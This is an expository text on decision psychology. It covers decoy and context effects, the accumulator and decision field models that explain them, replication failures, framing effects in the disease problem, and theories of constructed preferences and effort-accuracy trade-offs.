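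In *Distinguishing Among Models of Contextually Induced Preference Reversals*, Wedell showed people the same pair of gambles once with each decoy. In about 20 per cent of cases, they chose the safer gamble with the decoy that favoured it and the riskier gamble with the other decoy. A control decoy that both gambles dominated had no effect, so adding a bad gamble is not enough to change the choice.

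Wedell's design has no condition with only two gambles, but it can still reveal a failure of regularity. Without a decoy, the shares of the two gambles must add up to 100 per cent. If 60 per cent choose the safer gamble when the decoy favours it, and 55 per cent choose the riskier one when the decoy favours that, the shares add up to 115 per cent, so at least one gamble must have gained share from its decoy.

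The strength of the effect depends on the target's quality. The meta-analysis *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (Heath and Chatterjee, 1995) found violations of independence whichever brand the decoy favoured, but violations of regularity only when it favoured the higher-quality brand. Decoys took more customers from low-quality competitors than from high-quality ones.

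### From describing the effects to explaining them

Context effects are easy to write into a formula. In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from a model in which an option's share of choices is proportional to exp(u), where u is its utility, and let u depend on the other options. In the attraction effect, the decoy raises the target's utility, and in the similarity effect, a near-copy lowers the utility of the option it resembles. The compromise effect needs a term for a pair of options, because an option is in the middle only if there is one on each side. If two gambles are chosen equally often and adding a decoy that nobody chooses raises the target's utility by 0.4, the target's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

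With enough such terms, however, the formula can fit any pattern of choices. Explaining the choices requires showing how a chooser would arrive at the extra 0.4.

Huber and colleagues suggested one simple procedure, in which the chooser compares the options in pairs and counts how often each wins on an attribute. With only Wedell's two gambles, each wins once. When the 78 per cent chance of $10 is added, the safer gamble beats it on both attributes and the riskier gamble beats it only on the prize. The safer gamble then has three wins, the riskier one two and the decoy one. The chooser's goals haven't changed, and the chooser hasn't had to work out what any gamble is worth.

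But counting wins can't explain the compromise effect. With gambles of 83, 67 and 51 per cent, the middle one gets one win on each attribute, and each extreme gets two wins on one attribute and none on the other. All three tie if the attributes count equally, and if one attribute counts for more, the gamble that is best on it comes out ahead. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves the same limitation for a rule that chooses options according to their ranks on each attribute. The bargaining rule of de Clippel and Eliaz avoids this limitation by judging each option by its worse score, which favours the middle one.

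Tversky and Simonson's 1993 model uses the sizes of the differences between options as well as their direction. For each pair of options, the chooser adds up one option's advantages over the other and divides by the total of its advantages and disadvantages. She then adds these ratios to the option's ordinary value. If 16 percentage points of probability and $3 each count as one unit, each of Wedell's gambles is one unit better than the other on one attribute, so each has a ratio of 0.5 against the other. The safer gamble has no disadvantages against the 78 per cent decoy, so its ratio is 1. Against the same decoy, the riskier gamble has an advantage of 1.67 units and a disadvantage of 0.69, so its ratio is 0.71.

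This model of relative advantage also produces the compromise effect if the weight of a disadvantage grows faster than its size. But Usher, Elhalal and McClelland (2008) note in *The neurodynamics of choice, value-based decisions, and preference reversal* that it can't explain the similarity effect. A near-copy has only small advantages over the option it resembles, so the model gives no reason why adding it should hurt that option more than the other.

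### Running the attraction effect step by step

Two newer models produce all three effects, and both treat a decision as a race between the options. In the leaky competing accumulator, which Usher and McClelland extended to this kind of choice in 2004, each option has a running total of support. At every moment the chooser attends to one randomly picked attribute and compares each option with each of the others on it. An advantage of x units adds log(1 + x) to an option's support, while a disadvantage of x units subtracts log(1 + x) + [log(1 + x)]². Losses therefore count for more than gains of the same size, and the gap widens as the size increases.

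The total for an option, y, then changes by

(input from the comparisons) − k × y − w × (the sum of the other options' totals) + noise.

The second term makes earlier support for an option fade, and the third makes each option's total reduce the others. Totals can't fall below zero, and a small constant in every input keeps the options competing. In the standard version, the first option whose total reaches a threshold is chosen.

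Without a decoy, when the chooser attends to probability, the input is log 2, or 0.69, for the safer of Wedell's two gambles and −1.17 for the riskier one. These figures use the same units as before and leave out the constant. When she attends to the prize, the two figures swap. Each gamble's input averages −0.24, so neither has an advantage. Adding the 78 per cent chance of $10 changes the inputs as follows.

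| Attention on | Safer gamble (target) | Riskier gamble (competitor) | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.97 | −1.97 | 0.18 |
| Prize | −0.66 | 1.67 | −2.71 |
| Average | 0.15 | −0.15 | −1.27 |

The target now leads by 0.30 on average, and over many moments that lead usually outweighs the noise. The lead comes from the comparisons with the decoy, in which the target has only gains, whereas the competitor gains on the prize but loses on probability. If losses counted no more than gains of the same size, the target would lead by only 0.16.

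The same arithmetic also produces the compromise effect. When three gambles offer an 83 per cent chance of $12, a 67 per cent chance of $15 and a 51 per cent chance of $18, the middle gamble has two small disadvantages and averages −0.48. Each extreme gamble has one small disadvantage and one large one, and averages −0.84.

The similarity effect comes from the shifts in attention. When the chooser attends to probability, the 83 per cent gamble and its near-copy both gain support, so each is chosen some of the time. When she attends to the prize, the riskier gamble gains support and has no similar option to share those choices with.

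Although these shifts resemble two motives taking turns, one for safety and one for money, the argument about fluctuating tastes showed that turn-taking alone can't violate regularity. In Tversky's earlier model, elimination by aspects, for example, the chooser picks an attribute at random, discards the options that lack it, and repeats this with other attributes until one option is left. The model produces the similarity effect but always satisfies regularity. In the accumulator, the attraction effect comes from comparing options with one another, which a chooser with a single goal could also do.

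### Where the models disagree

The other model is decision field theory, which Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend applied to the three effects in 2001. As in the first model, attention shifts at random and totals fade. But decision field theory compares each option with the average of the others, counts gains and losses equally, allows totals to become negative, and makes similar options suppress one another more strongly than dissimilar ones.

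Those last two features produce the attraction effect. A decoy that keeps losing its comparisons ends up with a negative total. Suppression subtracts a fraction of that total from the other options, so it raises their totals. If the decoy's total is −2 and it suppresses the target with a strength of 0.2, the target gains 0.4. A more distant competitor, with a link of strength 0.05, gains only 0.1.

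Usher and colleagues object that neurons can't fire at negative rates, though Busemeyer and colleagues have suggested ways the brain could do something equivalent. Usher and colleagues also point out that if there are many poor options, all of them will acquire negative totals and send uninformative boosts. In the accumulator, poor options stop at zero and drop out.

The two models also make opposite predictions about a shopper who picks one extreme option and then learns that it has sold out. In decision field theory, the middle option strongly suppresses both extremes, so their totals tend to rise and fall together and they take choices from each other. When one extreme is chosen, the other's total is probably close behind, so a shopper who has to decide again quickly should often choose the other extreme. In the accumulator, the extremes' totals rise and fall at opposite times, so she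 should usually switch to the middle option.

Tsetsos, Usher and Chater (2010), in *Preference reversal in multiattribute choice*, simulated both models and judged the accumulator, which Usher had helped to devise, the more robust. The accumulator still depends on the assumption that losses count for more than gains, which is a matter of taste and doesn't follow from limited computing power. Loss aversion also doesn't easily explain the small effect that Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, found when people judged which rectangle was largest, a task with nothing to lose.

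Some of the preference for compromises may not be a context effect. Usher and colleagues gave 78 people sets of three products (for example, laptops with a 13-, 14- or 15-inch screen that got heavier as the screen got larger). People chose the middle one more often than either extreme, especially when the extremes were far apart. But 28 other people, who saw the middle product with only one extreme, showed a similar pattern. A person with one stable utility function may like balance, because if each attribute has diminishing value, two medium scores can be worth more than one high score and one low one.

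### Normalising values

Divisive normalisation, the computation to which Steverson and colleagues linked their imprecise chooser, starts more directly from a limit on the brain. A neuron's firing rate has a ceiling, and every signal costs energy. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that normalisation saves on signals, and that inconsistent choices are a by-product. In the basic formula, the signal for option i is

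K × vᵢ / (s + the sum of all the options' values),

where vᵢ is the option's value and K and s are constants.

Suppose K is 100, s is 2 and two options are worth 10 and 8. Their signals are 50 and 40. Adding an option worth 5 lowers the signals to 40 and 32, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 8. If random noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 5, the chance of picking the option worth 8 over the one worth 10 rises from 2.3 to about 5.5 per cent. Regularity fails, even though the chooser has one goal and values each option the same throughout.

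But this version helps whichever option is worse, rather than the one that resembles the decoy. If Wedell's two gambles are worth the same to the chooser, it helps neither. Applying the formula to each attribute separately doesn't solve the problem. The 78 per cent decoy raises the sum of the probabilities by 52 per cent, from 1.50 to 2.28, but the sum of the prizes by only 37 per cent, from $27 to $37. It therefore shrinks differences in probability more than differences in prizes, which hurts the safer gamble.

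Soltani, De Martino and Camerer proposed in 2012 that the brain scales values by their range. The decoy increases the gap between the largest and smallest prizes from $3 to $5 and leaves the range of probabilities unchanged. The competitor's $3 advantage now covers only three-fifths of the prize range, so it counts for less and the target becomes more attractive by comparison. This proposal revives the range explanation that Huber and colleagues tested, and it is also hard to reconcile with their finding that a more extreme decoy worked no better.

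### Pictures, words and failed replications

Nearly all the early experiments described products by two numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies testing whether decoys also work when people can see, taste or read about the options. Purely numerical descriptions produced a significant attraction effect in four cases out of five. Numbers accompanied by a picture or a verbal description produced one in two cases out of five. The 27 studies where people experienced at least one attribute directly or saw it without a number found no significant attraction effect.

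The most informative studies changed only how the options were displayed. One gave 791 people a choice between a 73 per cent chance of $12 and a 28 per cent chance of $33, with or without a decoy that offered a 28 per cent chance of $30. When the probabilities were shown as numbers, adding the decoy raised the share choosing the riskier gamble from 21 to 37 per cent. When they were shown as shaded slices of a wheel, the share went from 34 to 35 per cent.

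Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce several well-known results. In a study by Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan with 59 business students, 43 per cent chose a combined print and web subscription over the web version alone. When they could also buy the print version alone for the same price as the combined subscription, 72 per cent chose the combined one. Frederick and colleagues offered the same subscriptions to a much larger sample of picnickers. Among picnickers who had to choose one of the subscriptions, 26 per cent chose the combined one when the print version alone was not offered, and 23 per cent chose it when it was.

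Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 kinds of product. Only 11 gave reliable effects. That is more than the four or five expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, but significantly fewer than studies of that size should have found if the effect were general. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

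Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that a decoy will have little influence on someone who already clearly prefers the target or the competitor (quoted in Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2016). They expected more influence when preferences are weak, for instance because the person doesn't know the products. This could explain many failures to find the effect with familiar drinks or films. It explains the gambles less convincingly, because the same options produced an effect when shown as numbers but none when shown as wheels. Without a decoy, the riskier gamble's share was closer to half with wheels than with numbers, which may suggest weaker preferences with wheels, though a share near half can also come from strong preferences in both directions.

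People must also notice that the target dominates the decoy, and pictures can make that harder to see. But it should have been easy to see in the study with 791 people, because the target and the decoy had identical wheels and their prizes were $33 and $30. The format seems instead to have made people less inclined to compare the options attribute by attribute, as most of the models require them to do.

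However, decoys can also work without numbers. Farmer and colleagues found the effect when they showed probabilities and prizes as coloured squares in a grid. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) reports good evidence for it in two of three scatterplot experiments and an inconclusive result in the other. In *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023), Brendl, Atasoy and Samson separate the cases by whether the visual attributes are quantitative or qualitative. A grid of squares shows how much better one option is than another, whereas cherry and grape flavour have no obvious scale between them. That distinction fits the grids and scatterplots, but not the wheels, which also show a quantity.

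### When the decoy hurts the target

Adding a bad option sometimes makes a similar but better one less popular, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. In one of their studies, people tasted cherry and grape drinks, and adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the share of the normal grape drink from 53 to 39 per cent. In another, where people judged televisions' picture quality from a photo, adding a television with a poor picture reduced the share of a similar but better one from 53 to 35 per cent. Both differences narrowly missed statistical significance, and the television result didn't recur in a survey of 4,033 people.

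One possible reason is that a bad example puts people off the whole category. Frederick and colleagues cite the economist David Kreps's suggestion that thinking about mediocre French food might make excellent French food less appealing. A decoy can therefore affect a choice by reminding people of something about the target, as well as by being worse than it.

Later researchers have found clearer cases of repulsion. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* reviews evidence that the effect is more likely when attributes aren't numerical, and that it may depend on whether people examine one option at a time. The on-screen layout seems to matter too. If so, to predict whether a decoy will help or hurt, a model must first account for which comparisons people make.

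### How large a difference can a decoy overcome?

In most experiments the target and the competitor were about equally good, so people swayed by the decoy lost nothing. Farmer and colleagues varied the difference in expected value between the two. In their first experiment, 47 people viewed gambles one at a time and had five seconds in total to study each set. One pair was a 20 per cent chance of 40 points and a 44 per cent chance of 25, worth 8 and 11 points on average. The decoy still changed choices when the expected values differed by 3 points, but had no reliable effect when they differed by 6 or 9.

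A second experiment had no time limit and varied the difference in worth between the two gambles in percentage terms. For example, an 83 per cent chance of 12 points could appear with a 42 per cent chance of 24, 29, 48 or 96. When the gambles were described in words and numbers, the effect shrank steadily as the gap grew. It was still present when one gamble was worth twice as much as the other, but had practically disappeared when it was worth four times as much. When the gambles were shown as coloured squares, a smaller effect remained even at the largest gap.

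Decoys can lead people to choose gambles with lower expected values. The results at the larger gaps in expected value are less secure, because they depend on leaving out participants who often chose the decoy. Participants also received a flat payment or course credit, so choosing a worse gamble didn't cost them any money.

In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine and colleagues (2025) looked for decoy effects outside the laboratory by analysing a large set of wine purchases in the United Kingdom. Buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, and the bias was stronger when a wine beat a larger share of the others in this way. Frequent buyers showed much less bias. Nobody added or removed the inferior wines at random, so these data can't isolate their influence as cleanly as an experiment could. But the difference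 between frequent and occasional buyers fits Huber, Payne and Puto's view that decoys matter most to people who are unsure what they prefer.

The way the decoy's effect shrinks in Farmer and colleagues' experiments also fits that view. They connect it with a theory in which people can only estimate the value of each gamble, and the decoy gives them useful evidence about which one is better. When one gamble is worth four times as much as the other, a rough estimate is enough to choose between them without the decoy.

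## How the wording of a problem changes the choice

People's choices can change when the same problem is worded differently. Psychologists call this a framing effect. One example is the lung cancer study, in which respondents read either survival rates or death rates. In the best-known case, people gamble more when outcomes are described as losses than when the same outcomes are described as gains.

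### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that an unusual disease was about to reach the United States and would probably kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read how many people each programme would save, and another group of 155 read how many would die.

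| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | Saves 200 people (72% chose this) | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Die | 400 people die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die (78%) |

If a programme saves 200 of the 600, the other 400 die, so both groups chose between the same two programmes. Expected utility theory allows people to prefer either one, but not to switch when the wording changes. The share choosing the sure programme was 50 percentage points lower in the second group. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered the other version differently.

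Later experiments have reproduced the effect many times, though usually at about half the original size. Kühberger (2023) collects the estimates in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*. Most give the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and a similar measure exists for percentages. One estimate comes from the Many Labs project, in which Klein, Ratliff and colleagues had many laboratories repeat the same well-known experiments (*Investigating variation in replicability*, 2014). They pooled all the results, so selective publication can't have inflated their figure.

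| Evidence | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Original disease problem | 1.05 |
| 1998 meta-analysis of many kinds of framing experiment | 0.31 |
| 2018 update, corrected for selective publication | 0.52 |
| Many Labs replication | 0.60 |
| 2022 survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries | 0.61 |

A 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies similar to the disease problem found that 63 per cent of people chose a sure gain and 41 per cent chose a sure loss. More recently, DeKay and colleagues varied the numbers, the probabilities and what was at stake (people, animals, money or crops), and found an average difference of about 26 percentage points.

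### Gains, losses and the reference point

Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, which they had published two years earlier. In this theory, people first code each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, which has a value of zero. The "saved" wording suggests a reference point at which all 600 people die, so every survivor is a gain, whereas the "die" wording suggests one at which everybody lives, so every death is a loss.

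Each additional dollar gained or lost matters less the further it is from the reference point. The difference between winning $10 and winning $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and winning $120, and the same is true of losses. Losing a sum also usually hurts more than winning it pleases, so the value curve is steeper for losses.

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person values a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. With the "saved" wording, the sure programme is worth 200^0.88, or about 106, and the gamble is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93, so the sure programme has the higher value. With the "die" wording, the sure programme is worth −2.25 × 400^0.88, or about −439, and the gamble is worth two-thirds of −2.25 × 600^0.88, or about −418, so the gamble has the higher value.

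In this calculation, the switch comes entirely from the bend in the curve. The extra weight on losses multiplies the values of both programmes by 2.25, so it can't change their order. In prospect theory, people also underweight moderate and high probabilities, which strengthens the effect by making gambles over gains less attractive and gambles over losses less frightening.

Two findings don't fit prospect theory well. The 1992 version predicts that the framing effect reverses when the probabilities are low, but the 1999 meta-analysis found no such reversal. Kühberger also reports that the effect disappears when experimenters shorten the description of the gamble, for instance by leaving out the two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Prospect theory gives that outcome a value of zero, so leaving it out should make no difference.

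Fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna and Brainerd proposed in 1991, explains the second finding better. On this account, people reduce the numbers to a gist. The sure programme becomes "some people will be saved", and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or no one will", which sounds worse. When the outcomes are worded as deaths, "some people will die" sounds worse than "some people will die or no one will". If the gamble no longer mentions the chance of saving nobody, both programmes have the same gist, and people have no reason to favour the sure one.

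### A subtraction that people don't make

Both theories can count as limited computation, because in both, people evaluate the description they are given without converting it to a common form, such as the number of survivors. A person who wants only to save lives may still change her choice when the wording changes. If she always converted the descriptions, she would choose the same option in both versions, whatever the shape of her value curve.

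When experimenters do the subtraction for people and tell them that 200 will be saved and 400 will die, the effect disappears. It isn't clear whether this is because people see both numbers or both words, "saved" and "die". But Kühberger also describes an experiment in which people judged the programmes one at a time. The wording changed their opinion of the sure programme but had little effect on their opinion of the gamble, which already mentions a good outcome and a bad one.

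Tversky and Kahneman found a similar failure when they gave 150 people two decisions to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. In all, 73 per cent took the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second. Together, those choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent made the opposite choices, which give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, and so are $10 better either way. When 86 other people saw the combined bets, they all chose the better one. In a version with smaller sums, where one participant in ten played for real money, 60 per cent still chose the worse combination.

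The mistake is one of calculation. Caution might explain the first choice and boldness the second, but a cautious person and a bold one would both favour the better combination if they added up the amounts.

People don't always multiply the probabilities of successive stages either. Tversky and Kahneman described a game with a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, where the player would receive their choice of a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45. Players had to choose before the game began, and 74 per cent chose the $30. Other participants chose between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, which are the same two bets, and only 42 per cent chose the $30.

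Tversky and Kahneman accept that the effort of looking for other descriptions can sometimes justify using the one at hand. But they think prospect theory explains the details better than a general appeal to the effort of thinking. The two explanations are compatible. Saving effort could explain why people keep to the description they are given, but not why they take more risks when facing losses. Explaining that requires something like prospect theory's value curve, which the theory assumes rather than derives from any limit on computation.

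If people tried to convert one description into the other by subtracting, and ran out of mental capacity, those with better working memory should be less affected by the wording. A small study in 2010 found them more affected. *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect*, a preregistered replication with 425 people, found no significant relationship on the disease problem. Perhaps most people never try the conversion, in which case being able to do it wouldn't help them. Tversky and Kahneman note that people are normally unaware of alternative descriptions.

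The wording may also affect which arguments people think of first. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, had participants list their arguments. Those who read about gains listed arguments for the certain option earlier and more often than those who read about losses, and this difference helped explain their choices. Lawson, Larrick and colleagues (2021), in *Framing, Fast and Slow*, report that deliberative thinking makes people more consistent across wordings, which is what we would expect if further thought brings up arguments they had missed.

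### Deciding in one second

Another explanation, closer to drive conflict, is that the mind has a fast, emotional system that favors sure gains and avoids sure losses, and a slower one that calculates. Brain-imaging studies of this idea have produced conflicting results. The explanation also predicts that time pressure will make the framing effect larger, because the slower system has less chance to affect the choice.

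Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, tested how time pressure changes the effect of wording on the choices of 195 students. In each round, a student received an imaginary sum, such as $78, and could either keep $20 of it or take a 26 per cent chance of keeping it all. In the other version, the sure option was to lose $58, which also left the student with $20. With no time limit, students gambled 40 per cent of the time when the sure option was an amount to keep and 59 per cent when it was an amount to lose. With one second to answer, the figures were 31 and 65 per cent. Time pressure also increased the effect when the choices had real consequences.

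Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, repeated the experiment while tracking participants' eye movements. Time pressure again widened the gap, from 12 percentage points to 30, but only by reducing gambling in the gain version, from 52 to 34 per cent. In the loss version, gambling stayed at 64 per cent.

Under time pressure, participants chose after a single look on 54 per cent of trials, compared with 12 per cent when they had unlimited time. If they looked at only one option, they usually chose it. Gains and losses appeared in different shades of grey, which participants could distinguish out of the corner of their eye. The wording affected where they looked first. With a one-second limit, they looked first at the gamble on 32 per cent of gain trials and 60 per cent of loss trials.

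Participants also seemed to settle for the first option that was good enough. When the first option they looked at had a high expected value, they were less likely to look at the other, except when the first was a sure loss. Someone who only wants to earn money could behave this way when she has no time to look at everything, so time pressure could increase the framing effect without any conflict between emotion and reason.

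But the eye movements don't explain the whole framing effect. When participants had unlimited time, they looked at the options nearly five times per trial on average, and which option they looked at first didn't significantly affect their choice, but the wording still did. Roberts and colleagues also didn't control where participants looked, so the evidence that looking caused the choices is indirect.

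Time pressure doesn't always make the framing effect larger. Svenson and Benson found in 1993 that a 40-second limit made it smaller, including in the disease problem. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the format may matter, since time pressure has tended to increase the effect in studies that used pictures and reduce it in studies that relied more on text. If so, a fast emotional system can't be the main cause, but a search that depends on how the information is presented could produce both results.

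### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

These explanations assume that readers take both wordings to mean the same thing. David Mandel has argued that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the sure programme is better in the first version, and it makes sense to choose it only in that version.

Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58 per cent chose the sure programme when its outcome was described as people saved, and 26 per cent when it was described as people dying. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 per cent. The gap was half as large, but with only about 38 people in each group the reduction was not statistically significant.

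Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a classroom version for years. Among the 250 students in his two most recent classes, 63 per cent chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 lives, compared with 25 per cent when it was described as letting 400 people die. Mandel published a reply disputing parts of the replication. Some readers may well understand the numbers as he suggests, but the results from the larger samples indicate that this isn't the main cause of the effect.

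### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can give the listener useful information. They call this information leakage. In their view, rationality requires the same decision under both descriptions only when the listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice.

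Suppose that half of all treatments have a higher death rate than usual. Doctors quote the death rate for 60 per cent of these worse treatments and for 30 per cent of the others, and otherwise they quote the survival rate. A patient who hears a death rate should think there is a 67 per cent chance that the treatment is worse than usual (0.6 ÷ 0.9). If she hears a survival rate, the chance is 36 per cent (0.4 ÷ 1.1). So a patient's opinion of a treatment can reasonably depend on which rate she hears, provided that she doesn't already know what rates are normal.

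*Framing Effects and Rationality* (Sher and McKenzie, 2008) describes an experiment that tested whether speakers choose their words this way. Participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. The die had either five black sides and one white or the reverse. When three of the six rolls came up black, 83 per cent of participants with the mostly white die reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36 per cent of those with the mostly black die. People tend to mention whatever is more frequent than they expected.

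Listeners pick up on this. In another experiment, participants had a full glass of water and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour half the water into the empty glass and then to put down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. In follow-up questionnaires, participants showed no sign of having guessed the experiment's purpose.

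In 2017, Leong and colleagues tested whether such inferences are strong enough to produce a framing effect. Some participants read about a basketball player's performance in terms of shots made or shots missed, then estimated how well players shoot in general. Those who read about shots made gave lower estimates, which make the player look better by comparison. Other participants rated the player after reading a neutral description and one of these estimates. Their ratings showed the usual framing effect, even though they had not seen the original wording.

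These experiments make a good case that information leakage explains much of attribute framing, in which the wording describes one property of one thing (for example, beef that is 75 per cent lean or 25 per cent fat). Kühberger notes that this effect shrinks or disappears when people can try the product. This fits the leakage explanation, because someone who has tasted the beef has less need for a hint from the wording.

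The case is weaker for the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie write that they don't know whether information leakage is important there, but they offer some preliminary evidence. Participants read a full description of both programmes, said which they preferred and then described both to an imaginary committee. Among those who preferred the sure programme, 81 per cent described that programme by the number of people saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. If speakers are equally likely to prefer either programme, a listener who hears how many people the sure programme will save can be 63 per cent confident that the speaker prefers it. If she hears how many will die, she can be only 27 per cent confident.

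So the wording can amount to a recommendation. But these participants tended to mention both possible outcomes of the gamble, saving people and letting them die, whereas the disease problem uses one kind of wording throughout. Sher and McKenzie also didn't test whether listeners act on such recommendations.

Information leakage also doesn't easily explain framing effects where the wording carries no message. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, a computer showed every student both versions of each problem in random order, so neither version could reveal anyone's opinion. The students may have been responding out of a habit that serves them well in conversation, but that can't explain a similar effect in starlings. Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then gave them a choice between a sure four pellets and an even chance of two or six. The birds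 that expected seven were more willing to gamble.

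## The view that preferences are constructed when they are asked for

Preference reversals, context effects and framing effects have led many psychologists to doubt that people have a stored ranking of the options to consult. They think people often construct their preferences when asked, by a method that depends on the task. Slovic illustrates the idea with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research fits the third umpire best.

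He has in mind decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job, a house or a surgical treatment, rather than every choice. The blurb of the 2006 collection that Lichtenstein and Slovic edited includes a similarly cautious question, whether we must "sometimes" construct our preferences from whatever cues are available.

People can construct a preference by anchoring on a number and adjusting it, relying on the most important attribute, ignoring whatever the options have in common, or thinking of new considerations that favour one option. Different tasks encourage different methods. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, and 67 per cent chose the one that saved more lives but cost more per life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes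 equally attractive. Someone who filled in $40 million as the cost of the programme that saved more lives should reject it at its actual cost of $55 million. By this measure, only 4 per cent of people favoured that programme.

Slovic's explanation is that people who are choosing can pick the programme that is better on what matters most, whereas people filling in the blank have to trade lives against money. He adds that the simpler method is easier to justify to others. The difference may therefore arise partly because people want to justify their answers, and not only because they want to save effort.

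### Choosing a method by effort and accuracy

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson proposed that people choose a decision method by weighing its effort against its likely accuracy. To measure effort, they broke each method into elementary operations, such as reading a number or adding two numbers. The table below adapts a problem from *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988), with one rating changed. An employer has rated four job candidates on each attribute from 2 (poor) to 7 (excellent) and weighted the attributes by importance.

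| Candidate | Leadership (weight 6) | Creativity (weight 4) | Experience (weight 2) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 7 | 4 | 60 |
| Ben | 2 | 7 | 2 | 44 |
| Cara | 6 | 4 | 3 | 58 |
| Dan | 5 | 7 | 2 | 62 |

If the employer multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results, she hires Dan. For each candidate, she reads three weights and three ratings, multiplies three times and adds twice. For all four candidates, that makes 24 readings, 12 multiplications and 8 additions. She also needs three comparisons to find the highest total, so she performs 47 operations in total.

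She could instead use a lexicographic rule, choosing the candidate who is best on the most important attribute and looking at other attributes only to break a tie. She reads the three weights and makes two comparisons to find the largest. She then reads the four leadership ratings, makes three comparisons and hires Cara. This takes 12 operations, or 15 if discarding each beaten candidate counts as an operation. With the same weights, she may therefore hire Dan when she has plenty of time and Cara when she is in a hurry.

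Bettman and colleagues trained seven people to use six such rules and timed them. On problems of this size, the weighted sum took 48 seconds on average and the lexicographic rule took 19. They estimated that each multiplication took about 2.2 seconds, each reading 1.2 and each addition 0.8. These times varied little between rules but differed from person to person. When participants were later free to use any method, the three who were relatively slow at arithmetic searched the information in a way that suggested they were using shortcuts. This suggests that two people with the same goal could choose differently because one finds multiplication harder, though seven people are too few to establish it.

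In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) simulated ten rules on thousands of random problems to measure how much accuracy the shortcuts lose. They scored each choice by its weighted sum, rescaled so that a random pick averages 0 and the best available option scores 1. In the table, a random pick averages 56, so hiring Cara scores (58 − 56)/(62 − 56), or one-third. The lexicographic rule usually scores much higher. When some attributes were much more important than others, it scored about 0.9 with about 40 per cent of the effort needed to compute the weighted sum.

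The shortcuts compared even better with the weighted sum when time was short. When Payne and colleagues stopped every rule after 50 operations, the weighted sum's score fell to 0.2 in one type of problem, because time could run out before it reached some of the options. A version of elimination by aspects that starts with the most important attribute fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. An agent with one fixed goal and little time should therefore switch methods, even though this will sometimes make its choices inconsistent. In two experiments, Payne and colleagues found that people adapted to time pressure and to the type of problem, largely in the ways that worked well in the simulation.

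Some psychologists doubt that weighing several attributes takes so much effort. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch found that people who could see all the information at once often combined it quickly, in a way that resembled a weighted sum. Bettman and colleagues' participants had to uncover one number at a time with a mouse and follow a prescribed sequence, which probably slowed the weighted sum. If people can weigh attributes almost automatically, effort is a less convincing explanation for choices like these, though it could still explain why people don't search for information that is hard to find.

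### Searching memory in a particular order

In many decisions, people must retrieve the relevant considerations from memory. Query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed in 2007, holds that people do this by asking themselves questions in sequence, and that the order affects the preference they arrive at. Columbia Business School's *Query Theory and Aspect Listing* gives the example of choosing between a $40 gift card today and a $45 card in a week. A person might first look for reasons to take the $40 card now (there is a book she wants to read) and then for reasons to wait (she doesn't need anything yet). Retrieving the first set of reasons makes the second set harder to recall, so the question she asks first tends to bring up more reasons.

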